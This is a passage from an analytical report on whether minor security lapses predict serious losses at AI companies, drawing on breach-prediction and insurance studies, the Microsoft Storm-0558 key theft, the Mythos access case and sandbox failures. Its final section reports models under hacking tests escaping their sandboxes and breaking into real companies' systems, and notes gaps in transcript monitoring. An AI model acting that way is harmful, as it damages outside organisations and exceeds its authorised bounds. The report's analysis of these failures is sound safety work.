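| 2.35% | 212 of 235 | 977 of 9,765 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 32% |

Insurance records suggest that these base rates are realistic. The middle rate comes from *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, for which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan counted incidents among about 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* lists between 0.85 and 5.39 claims per 100 policies in Europe and the UK, depending on the year and customer size.

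The rate in Liu's data was far lower, with fewer than 1,000 reported victims among about 2.9 million organisations. At that rate, only about 0.3% of the flagged organisations would be reported victims. The true rate must be higher, since Liu and colleagues believe that most incidents go unreported. They also point out that a program that never flagged any organisation would be more than 99% accurate, so their headline accuracy of 90% is much less informative than the two separate rates.

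The absence of a flag is quite reassuring by comparison. At a base rate of 1%, ten of the 8,920 unflagged organisations are victims, or about one in 900.

An insurer can use a flag that is wrong 92% of the time, because it can charge every flagged company more as long as the group as a whole will make more claims. A regulator who accused each flagged company of being about to lose its data would usually be wrong.

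### Which faults were informative

Of the four kinds of feature, the misconfigurations were the worst predictor when the team used each kind alone. They were very useful when combined with the others, accounting for about a third of the program's total measure of feature importance. A bad setting is therefore more informative when an organisation's other behaviour is already known.

Patterns in malicious activity were the best single set of predictors. Within that set, the length and frequency of periods of activity counted about twice as much as the number of blacklisted addresses. Length separates an organisation that cleans up infected computers within days from one that leaves them for weeks, even if both have the same number of infections. Liu's team suggested that people and procedures are better for prediction because they change more slowly than threats do.

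This gives some statistical support for paying more attention to Microsoft's renewed storage link and Anthropic's repeated source-code leak than to the original mistakes. But the study measured how long computers stayed on blacklists, so it applies to a dismissed alert or a packaging error only by analogy.

The most informative misconfiguration was a high share of websites with untrusted certificates. A certificate lets a browser check that a website is genuine, and an organisation that neglects its certificates may neglect the rest of its website too. Liu's team thought this fault predicted incidents well because most of them were attacks on websites. If so, a fault best predicts later failures in the same part of the organisation, roughly as the separate-controls explanation suggests.

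The team also tested the program on five of the most famous breaches of 2014. At one threshold, it would have flagged Sony Pictures, eBay, Home Depot and a hosting supplier used by JPMorgan Chase, and narrowly missed the retailer Target. This is weak evidence that the program works, because about 10% of organisations without a reported incident also exceeded the threshold, and five cases are too few to measure its accuracy.

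The researchers say their method is not aimed at highly targeted political attacks, so Sony's high score is weak evidence that it can predict attacks by states, even though the US government blamed North Korea for that breach. The largest of the team's three databases contributed 368 attacks on web applications and only 16 cases of espionage, so the program had few examples from which to learn what precedes espionage. Two of the researchers also worked for QuadMetrics, a security company, and the paper recommends using the method in insurance and in choosing suppliers.

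### Whether different faults have a shared cause

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks* (Zhang, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014), tested the common-cause explanation more directly. If careless habits spread through a whole organisation, unrelated faults should tend to occur together. The study looked for eight kinds of fault across the internet. Among the faults it found were 22,284 mail servers that would forward a stranger's messages and about 98,000 addresses where outsiders could reach a server's remote controls, which manufacturers say should stay on a private network.

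The team grouped these faults by autonomous system, a large block of the internet run by one operator, such as an internet provider. They compared every pair of faults using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Of the 28 pairs, 25 had a correlation too large to dismiss as chance, but most were weak, and the highest was 0.46.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that organisational culture was responsible. Different teams usually run the mail servers, websites and routers, but they share a hiring process, daily procedures and awareness of security. The data fit that idea but suggest the effect is modest. If culture were the main cause of these faults, most of the correlations should have been much higher, even allowing for some poor measurements. An operator's badly run mail servers are therefore only weak evidence of how it runs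 its websites.

The team averaged each operator's rankings on six of the faults, and this combined score had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of the operator's addresses on blacklists. The highest correlation for any single fault was 0.59. Squaring 0.64 gives about 0.41, so the combined fault ranking accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation in the blacklist ranking.

Blacklisting is a limited measure of failure because it mainly shows that a network sends spam or hosts malware, not whether anyone has stolen the owner's secrets. *Risky Business* (2019) also found that misconfigured encryption, publicly reachable insecure services and file sharing were more common in organisations with more botnet infections (malware that lets an attacker remotely control large groups of computers).

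Correlation also doesn't establish that the faults caused the malicious activity. Networks in poorer countries had more faults and more blacklisted addresses, so a lack of money could have produced both. Zhang's team used an algorithm that infers causes from patterns of correlation, and concluded that mismanagement contributed to malicious activity after allowing for national income and business relationships, which they called coarse measures. The analysis couldn't rule out unmeasured causes, such as each operator's security budget.

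### What insurance claims add

Insurers have records of serious incidents that never become public. Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security scores at the start of each year with the malicious attacks that led to an insurance notification or claim during that year. The scores came from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning them from outside.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the best-rated companies |
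|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

The worst-rated companies were almost five times as likely to have an incident as the best-rated, but their risk in any year was probably still low. The best-rated group's rate cannot have been higher than the overall average of 2.35%, so the worst-rated group's cannot have been higher than about 11%.

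Of the 13 measures that Marsh McLennan found significant, how quickly a company installs fixes for known software weaknesses correlated most closely with incidents. This again suggests that the speed of routine repairs is a better predictor than the existence of a fault. Certificates, the most useful misconfiguration in Liu's study, ranked only eleventh. Bitsight's certificate measure isn't identical to Liu's, but the difference in rank suggests that the faults worth watching depend on the kind of incident.

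Both companies had a commercial interest in a positive result. Bitsight sells the ratings, supplied them for the study and hosts the paper on its website. Marsh McLennan arranges cyber insurance and, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*, agreed to use Bitsight's ratings to advise its clients. The paper recommends that companies use good Bitsight results to negotiate better insurance. However, Marsh McLennan did the analysis without sharing its claims data with Bitsight, and an insurer that trusted useless ratings would lose money.

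Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, found an even larger difference in 2024. The 20% of companies with the weakest controls were almost seven times as likely to make a claim as the 20% with the strongest, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024). The study covered more than 62,000 companies, according to Bitsight's *Gallagher Re's Scanning the Horizon*. It compared each company's controls when the insurer assessed it with the claims that followed, as Pocock and Poynter explain in *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers*. Pocock told Carrier Management (2024) that the study had "established a direct link" between weak controls and higher claims.

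Gallagher Re also used Bitsight's data, so its study is only partly independent of Marsh McLennan's. An earlier, more cautious Gallagher Re report, quoted in Insurance Business' *Can scanning tech predict cyber claims?*, found that only a small percentage of the scanning data predicted claims, though scanning was good at identifying the worst 20% of risks.

### The effect of size

Company size complicates these studies, as it did Wiz's scan, because a big company is likely to have both more visible faults and more data worth stealing. Gallagher (2022) called revenue the greatest predictor of claims, and the number of internet addresses was among the key predictors in the 2024 study. Marsh McLennan's paper describes no adjustment for size. Some of the gap between good and bad companies in these studies could therefore be due to size.

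Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, partly avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself in other years. A hospital's size and type change little from one year to the next, so they can't explain why a breach was more likely when its rating was lower. Bitsight again supplied the ratings, but the researchers were at universities and took the breach data from a public government database. They used only ratings from before each breach, because Bitsight lowers a company's rating after a breach.

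Each additional rating point lowered the odds of a breach by 0.6%. Ratings differ by hundreds of points, and at this rate an increase of 100 points would cut the odds by about 45%. The estimates were very uncertain. A hospital with a rating of 300 had an estimated 49% probability of a breach in a year, with a margin of error from about 22% to 77%. The paper is also inconsistent about hospitals with low ratings, giving a probability of 14% to 33% in the abstract but 38% to 49% in the main text. None of these figures is a base rate for hospitals in general, because Choi and Johnson deliberately selected 257 hospitals that had been breached and 331 similar ones that had not.

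A later Marsh McLennan study compared companies' cyber insurance claims with their own answers about 12 security controls. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, which means that companies that didn't rehearse were only about 1.15 times as likely to have one. According to Insurance Portal, the researchers also stressed deploying controls across the whole company, since an attacker can use any machine the controls don't cover.

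### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones is much older than computer security. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, popularized it in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would reduce the major ones in proportion.

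Later critics questioned both the numbers and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can now examine Heinrich's original records. It is also unclear how Heinrich could have counted no-injury accidents, which companies had little reason to write down. Manuele added that Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents changed between editions of Heinrich's book.

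Even an accurate ratio would not mean that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones, because different accidents have different causes. A hypothetical plant has 100 cut hands a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, and two gas leaks, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The expected number of deaths per year is 0.01 from the cuts and 0.1 from the leaks. If gloves halve the number of cuts, the plant's accident count falls by 49%, but its expected deaths fall by less than 5%.

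Heinrich's reasoning works better within a single type of accident. Gas leaks that did not ignite, for example, are a good warning of one that will. Similarly, a public lapse at an AI company is a useful warning if it could have led to the loss of something important under slightly different circumstances. The leaked key that Wiz found, which opened 1,000 private models, clearly meets this test, but Anthropic's blog drafts do not.

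### The refinery with falling injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP appointed an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

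Personal safety concerns hazards such as falls, burns and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one or two people. Process safety means keeping flammable or poisonous materials inside the equipment. Boots, handrails and reminders to be careful can improve personal safety, but process safety depends on maintenance, working alarms, sound design and trained operators. BP's injury rates were accurate, but they measured personal safety, and the panel found that relying on them had given the company false confidence about process safety.

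The Baker panel's finding is good evidence for the separate-controls explanation, but it is not reassuring, because it shows that separate controls can fail while the ordinary ones improve. By the same reasoning, an AI company could pass every scan of its website and still let too many employees copy its model weights.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, found that workers had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the refinery, and that flammable liquid had escaped from a connected vent stack. The same stack had released flammable material eight times between 1994 and 2004. Those releases were smaller versions of the final accident, and they were a far better warning of it than the number of tripping accidents.

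A single count of an AI company's lapses would have the same weakness as BP's injury rate. It would treat an exposed image on a website the same as an unexplained download from the system that stores the model weights. Companies and regulators would learn more from a separate record of failures in the controls that protect higher-stakes assets, including failures that did no harm.

### Hospital teams that reported more mistakes

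The number of recorded errors also depends on whether people report them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson examined medication errors in eight units at two hospitals and surveyed the staff about their leaders and teamwork. The better-led units recorded more errors, though she had expected them to have fewer.

Edmondson suspected that people in those units were simply more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found that people talked about errors much more openly in some units than in others, and that the more open units generally had more recorded errors. In the less open units, nurses feared blame and had good reason to keep quiet.

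The study was small, and nobody knew the actual number of mistakes in each unit, so it does not prove that the better-led units were safer. Some might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But the study shows how a ranking by recorded errors could put the best-managed unit last.

The same could happen to AI companies that publish their lapses, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. If customers and regulators think less of a company every time it discloses a lapse, other companies will learn to disclose less.

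This is a reason to give less weight to the number of published lapses, but not to ignore their details. A company that honestly reports the same fault twice has still failed to fix it. Publishing a lapse also differs from telling a colleague about a mistake, since a company may publish only because the law requires it or users have already noticed. OpenAI's silence about the forum breach showed that a company's candour about small lapses is weak evidence that it will be candid about large ones.

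Edmondson's result applies most strongly to errors that a company finds and reports itself. The number of lapses that outsiders find depends less on the company's willingness to talk, although it still depends on who is looking. A company whose own staff find most of its lapses is probably in better condition than one that usually learns of them from outsiders, even if it has published more of them.

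### What carries over to AI companies

The security studies give good reason to think that visible carelessness predicts ordinary breaches, including at AI companies. These companies use the same kinds of cloud services, passwords and web servers as everyone else, and the same criminals attack them. A customer can reasonably use this evidence when deciding whether to give a developer private data.

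A single lapse reported in the news is weaker evidence than the forecasts, though. Liu's ratio of 9 came from 258 features measured the same way for every organisation. A news story about one exposed database is more like one feature, measured only at the company that happened to attract attention, so its ratio is probably much lower.

The studies also compared very different organisations, some of them extremely badly run, but the leading AI developers may differ less. In Marsh McLennan's figures, companies rated between 700 and 750 were only 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as those rated higher. If the leading developers all fall in those two bands, their ratings will hardly help anyone choose between them.

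Thefts by states are harder to predict from small faults, because a strong enough attacker can defeat careful and careless companies alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group would succeed against 40% of careless companies and 5% of careful ones, making a successful theft eight times as likely at a careless company. If a state's best operation would succeed against 95% of careless companies and 80% of careful ones, the ratio would be only about 1.2. Basic controls would still be worthwhile, since they stop the criminals and force the state to spend more, but their absence would be weak evidence of which company a state would steal from.

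The base rate for the theft of important model weights is also unknown. If it were one in 1,000 companies a year and a lapse had a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability of theft after a lapse would be about 0.9%. That would be far too low to conclude that a theft had happened or would happen. But because a company cannot recall stolen weights, the increase from 0.1% could easily justify an independent inspection.

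None of the security studies measured the risk from a bribed or disgruntled employee with legitimate access. Liu's team explicitly excluded deliberate misuse by insiders, and an outside scan cannot show how many people have permission to copy a file. Yet an insider might be the easiest way to get an asset that a company has protected well against everyone else.

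## Cases in which keys, weights or restricted models were lost

The breach studies began with visible faults and looked for later losses. An investigator can also start from a serious loss and ask whether an ordinary lapse caused or preceded it. Few losses of higher-stakes assets have a public account detailed enough for this. In the best documented one, hackers used a Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email in 2023. The others include a Google engineer's theft of research secrets and outsiders' reported use of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos in April 2026.

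### The Microsoft key that opened government email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that studies major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

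When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short digital statement of who the person is, signed with a secret key. The mail server then checks the signature instead of the password before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore create a validly signed token in another person's name.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and that should not have opened a government department's mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018 the company began publishing details of its consumer and business keys in one place, and told developers to check which kind of key had signed each token. Its code library for checking signatures did not do this automatically, but the mail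 team's developers assumed that it did when they switched to the combined list in 2022. OpenAI had also overestimated what a library did, but Microsoft had written both the library and the program that relied on it.

With the key and this flaw together, Storm-0558 could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations.

### What the Board blamed

The Cyber Safety Review Board described a "cascade" of avoidable errors, several of which could each have stopped the attack or limited it.

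| Failure at Microsoft | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 and had not automated the job | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 |
| It had no alert for old keys | The teams responsible got no automatic reminder |
| Its mail system did not check which kind of key had signed a token | A consumer key opened government accounts |
| It had no check for tokens that its own system would not have produced | It did not notice the forgeries |
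| It did not have the relevant logs | It could not tell how or when the hackers got the key |

Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped after a major cloud outage linked to that process. The initial pause was defensible, but it is much harder to defend going two years without an alternative, particularly as Microsoft had already automated key replacement for its business accounts.

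Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department, which had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access. The department's security staff had written their own alert rule, "Big Yellow Taxi". They noticed unusual activity on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day, a month after the first access Microsoft could identify. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log. The Commerce Department could not fully examine its own past activity because Microsoft had not collected that data for customers without the more expensive licence.

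The Board pointed to routine work that Microsoft had left undone, and it found that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. These findings are stronger evidence of carelessness than the break-in alone, because a strong attacker could also get into careful companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state-backed group.

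Unlike OpenAI's account of its caching bug, that comparison shows whether similar companies had the missing safeguard. If most of them did, its absence is stronger evidence about Microsoft's own practices. But the Board relied partly on interviews with those providers, which compete with Microsoft, so the comparison may make them look better than they are.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also cited a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers whom the US government has linked to Russian intelligence accessed source code, internal systems and senior staff's email. It suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until it had substantially improved security, so that the two would not compete for resources. That concern about competing resources is close to the common-cause explanation.

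### Microsoft's corrected account of the theft

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft explained how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key.

1. In April 2021, the system that signs consumer tokens crashed, and the computer saved a snapshot of the failed program, called a crash dump.
2. The system should have removed the key from the snapshot, but a software fault left it in.
3. Staff moved the crash dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the ordinary corporate network, where a scan for secrets missed the key.
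4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who could use the debugging system.

Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable explanation and said its technical investigation was complete. Soon after publishing the post, it realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Microsoft had earlier told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not judge whether their data was still at risk.

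In its correction, Microsoft kept the general theory that operational errors let the key leave the secure network and that the hackers reached it through the engineer's account, but withdrew the claim that the software fault had put the key in the crash dump. It also said that moving crash dumps out of the secure network had not been prohibited at the time, whereas the original post had called it standard practice. Microsoft had tested 46 theories, including insider theft and a quantum computer attack, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

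The takeover of the engineer's account is better established. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave the engineer, who worked there, a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The hackers were in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about its identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that they took the key then. It had meant to retire the key in March 2021.

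The secure network had many of the controls that RAND recommends for model weights, including dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware login devices. Under Microsoft's theory, the key left the network during routine debugging despite these controls, and the hackers then reached it through a laptop from a newly acquired company. If that theory is wrong, the key got out by a route that Microsoft hasn't identified and may not have closed.

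The correction is also a reason to be cautious about company post-mortems. OpenAI's explanation of its caching bug was credible largely because an outside developer had reproduced the fault. Microsoft's explanation was just as specific, but no outsider could check whether the crash dump contained the key.

### The signing key and the storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers were exposing 38 terabytes of private data during much of the same period.

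| Date | Signing key | Storage link |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | | A researcher publishes the link |
| March 2021 | Microsoft's planned retirement date, which it missed | |
| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 is in the corporate network | |
| October 2021 | | Someone renews the expired link until 2051 |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to victims' email | |
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department alerts Microsoft | |
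| 22 June 2023 | | Wiz reports the link |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the key | Microsoft disables the link |

(The Board also says that Microsoft worked out on about 26 June that the hackers were using the key, which is hard to square with the invalidation date.)

No causal link between the two incidents is known. Microsoft traces the 2021 intrusion to the engineer's device and said the storage leak had put no other internal services at risk, although the storage account held employees' passwords and secret keys throughout the intrusion.

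The storage leak could not have served as a public warning either. By the time Wiz reported it to Microsoft, Storm-0558 had been reading email for at least five weeks. Someone judging Microsoft's security in early 2023 from its published lapses would not have known about the leak.

The two incidents do involve similar faults. In both, Microsoft failed to retire a credential in 2021, and it stayed valid long after it should have expired. Microsoft's scan for exposed secrets had dismissed the storage link, and the company's investigation of the stolen key also found limitations in its scanning tools. The common-cause explanation predicts such similarities, but they are only moderate evidence for it, because old credentials are a problem at many large companies and any two long lists of faults will probably have a few in common.

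### A Google engineer and his employer's research

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says the material included hardware blueprints and details of the software Google uses to train large language models in its data centres. These are research secrets, and nothing in the reports suggests that he took model weights.

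Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions in August 2026. Unlike theft, economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding had founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models, and prosecutors said the company planned to copy and improve on Google's computing platform.

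On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026) put the fine at $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

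If the judge was right to acquit, the theft is stronger evidence of a weakness at Google than it would have been if Ding had been working for the Chinese government. A state operation might belong to one of the two strongest classes of attacker in RAND's table, which few companies can defend against. An employee who wants to start a business belongs to the third class, which RAND's third security level is meant to stop.

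Liu's forecasts and similar outside scans cannot predict insider thefts like this one. The Next Web credits Google with detecting the theft, reporting it and testifying. Google therefore did better than Microsoft at noticing its own loss, though it did not prevent it.

### Outsiders who reportedly used Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general sale because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the company gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

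Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. Other outlets mostly repeated its account, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic's own statements are much narrower.

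| Question | Bloomberg's reporting | Anthropic's statements that week |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | Yes, with screenshots and a live demonstration as proof | It was investigating a report that they had |
| How did they get in? | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | The report concerned the systems of an outside supplier |
| Did they reach anything else? | The source claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models | It had found no sign of access beyond the supplier's systems |

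The Bloomberg column draws on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises the report in more detail. Anthropic's answers come partly from CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The two columns do not contradict each other, except perhaps on the other unreleased models. Anthropic's statements described an ongoing investigation and gave no findings, so Bloomberg's explanation of how the group got in remains unconfirmed.

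In that explanation, the group used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It guessed the model's address from the way Anthropic had named the locations of earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote that the group knew the naming pattern from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. If so, an ordinary breach at one company helped outsiders reach a higher-stakes asset at another.

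If this is accurate, the need to guess the address suggests that the login was meant for other models, and that the supplier's system did not check whether its holder was allowed to use Mythos. An evaluator whom Anthropic had cleared to use the model would presumably have known where to find it. A secret address is a poor substitute for that check, because anyone who knows the pattern can work it out. The lapse would be an ordinary access-control fault, similar to the missing ownership check on OpenAI's server in 2023, but it would have mattered far more here because it exposed a restricted model.

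Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack". David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of 50 organisations had a 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. One leak is therefore weak evidence that a typical partner was careless. It reflects more on Anthropic's decision to rely on so many partners. Lindner also speculated that China must already have access.

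Anthropic's two publishing errors came less than two weeks before the announcement, so someone who had treated them as a warning would have seen a more serious incident follow almost at once. That timing fits the common-cause explanation. But the incidents are not directly connected by the reported route, since according to the reports the access came through the contractor and the Mercor data, not the blog drafts or the Claude Code source.

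### Using a model and having its weights

Even according to Bloomberg's report, the group could only send requests to Mythos. It did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still monitor its requests, limit the answers and close the account.

Even temporary access to Mythos can do lasting damage, because a user could ask it to find flaws in a widely used program and keep the answers after losing access. The group reportedly avoided such requests so that Anthropic would not notice it, and described itself as curious. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after the announcement, so a group with worse intentions might have had access for as long.

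The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, relaying a WIRED report, says the White House later told Anthropic to cut off the Korean company SK Telecom, an approved Mythos partner, because of alleged ties to China. Anthropic did so immediately, and SK Telecom denied the ties. Anthropic had given the company access deliberately, so this was not a security lapse. But it is another risk of sharing a restricted model, since the developer, the partner and the government may disagree about who should have it.

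Fewer thefts of weights are publicly known, and RAND's 2024 count included only one or two leaks. A low count is less reassuring for weights than for keys. Storm-0558 had to use its key on Microsoft's servers, where the State Department's alert rule caught it, but a developer that misses the copying of its weights may not get another chance to notice the theft.

### Which routes recur

In all three detailed cases, the asset was reportedly taken using access that the company had given someone. Ding was an employee, the Mythos group used a contractor's login, and Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network through an engineer's account, though it is unproven that this is how the group got the key. Wiz, by contrast, found DeepSeek's database on an open server.

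Two of the cases also involved other companies. Microsoft gave a corporate login to an engineer from a business it had just bought, without detecting that hackers had compromised the engineer's device. Anthropic reportedly depended on a contractor and was exposed by a breach at Mercor. The number of public lapses may therefore be a weaker warning than facts about access, such as how many people can reach an asset, how many of them work elsewhere, and whether the company checks each person's permission for each asset.

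The three cases can't show how often these routes lead to a loss, because only cases that ended in one were included. Almost every large company has contractors, acquisitions and employees with access to secrets, and most of these may never cause a serious loss.

There are also too few cases to tell whether small lapses come before serious losses. Wiz found leaked keys at 65% of the AI companies it examined. Even if lapses were unrelated to serious losses, the chance that three companies with serious losses had all leaked a key would be 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%. That chance falls below 5% only with seven such companies, and there are fewer than seven well-documented cases.

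Investigators also look harder after a disaster. The Board interviewed 20 organisations and individual experts about Microsoft's intrusion and the wider industry, and hardly any company could face that much scrutiny without some embarrassing findings. Losses that nobody noticed are also missing from the record, and they probably include thefts by the most skilled attackers.

A fair comparison also needs intrusions that did not reach a higher-stakes asset, but companies have little reason to publicise them. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, describes a possible example. Researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems, where they reached sales, personnel and IT data, including some Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral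 reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights.

This pattern fits the separate-controls explanation for weights only if the researchers tried to reach them and failed, and it is unclear from the summary whether they tried. The pattern is less encouraging for research secrets, which employees may discuss on Slack.

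## Configuration errors in the testing of capable models in 2026

In the losses described so far, people obtained something a company was meant to protect. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reported a different kind of failure, in which a model under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. Some of the models' behaviour was new, but many of the companies' errors were ordinary, such as an open connection, an unchecked assumption and an alert that staff decided not to act on.

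These errors are a more direct test of the separate-controls explanation than a leaked blog draft. If that explanation is right, companies should take more care where a mistake would do more harm, and they knew these tests were risky. To measure how well a model can hack, a tester turns off the filters that normally block hacking and tells the model to break into a mock computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The main protection for outsiders is then the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the model runs. An ordinary setup error in the sandbox suggests that the extra protection was missing where the company had the most reason to provide it.

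### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real company.

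In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found the first signs of them on 23 July, so the fault went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic was looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a separate attack two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, using evidence that had been in its records for months. By 30 July it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

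Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, helps explain the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it didn't say how large its samples were. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed them all slightly more than half the time. But the fault was in the environment rather than in those six runs, so checking the connection before the tests began should have found it.

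Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its blog drafts had similarly depended on one setting to keep them private.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, whereas Claude had used an open path. The comparison may favour Anthropic's model but not its operational rigor, because a company can check whether a machine is online but can't repair a flaw that nobody has found.

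### One supplier and four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, tests models for several leading developers and was involved in one of OpenAI's incidents as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model in one of Irregular's supposedly offline tests had attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name. The next day, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular's explanation was again an accidental internet connection and a fictional name that matched a real web address.

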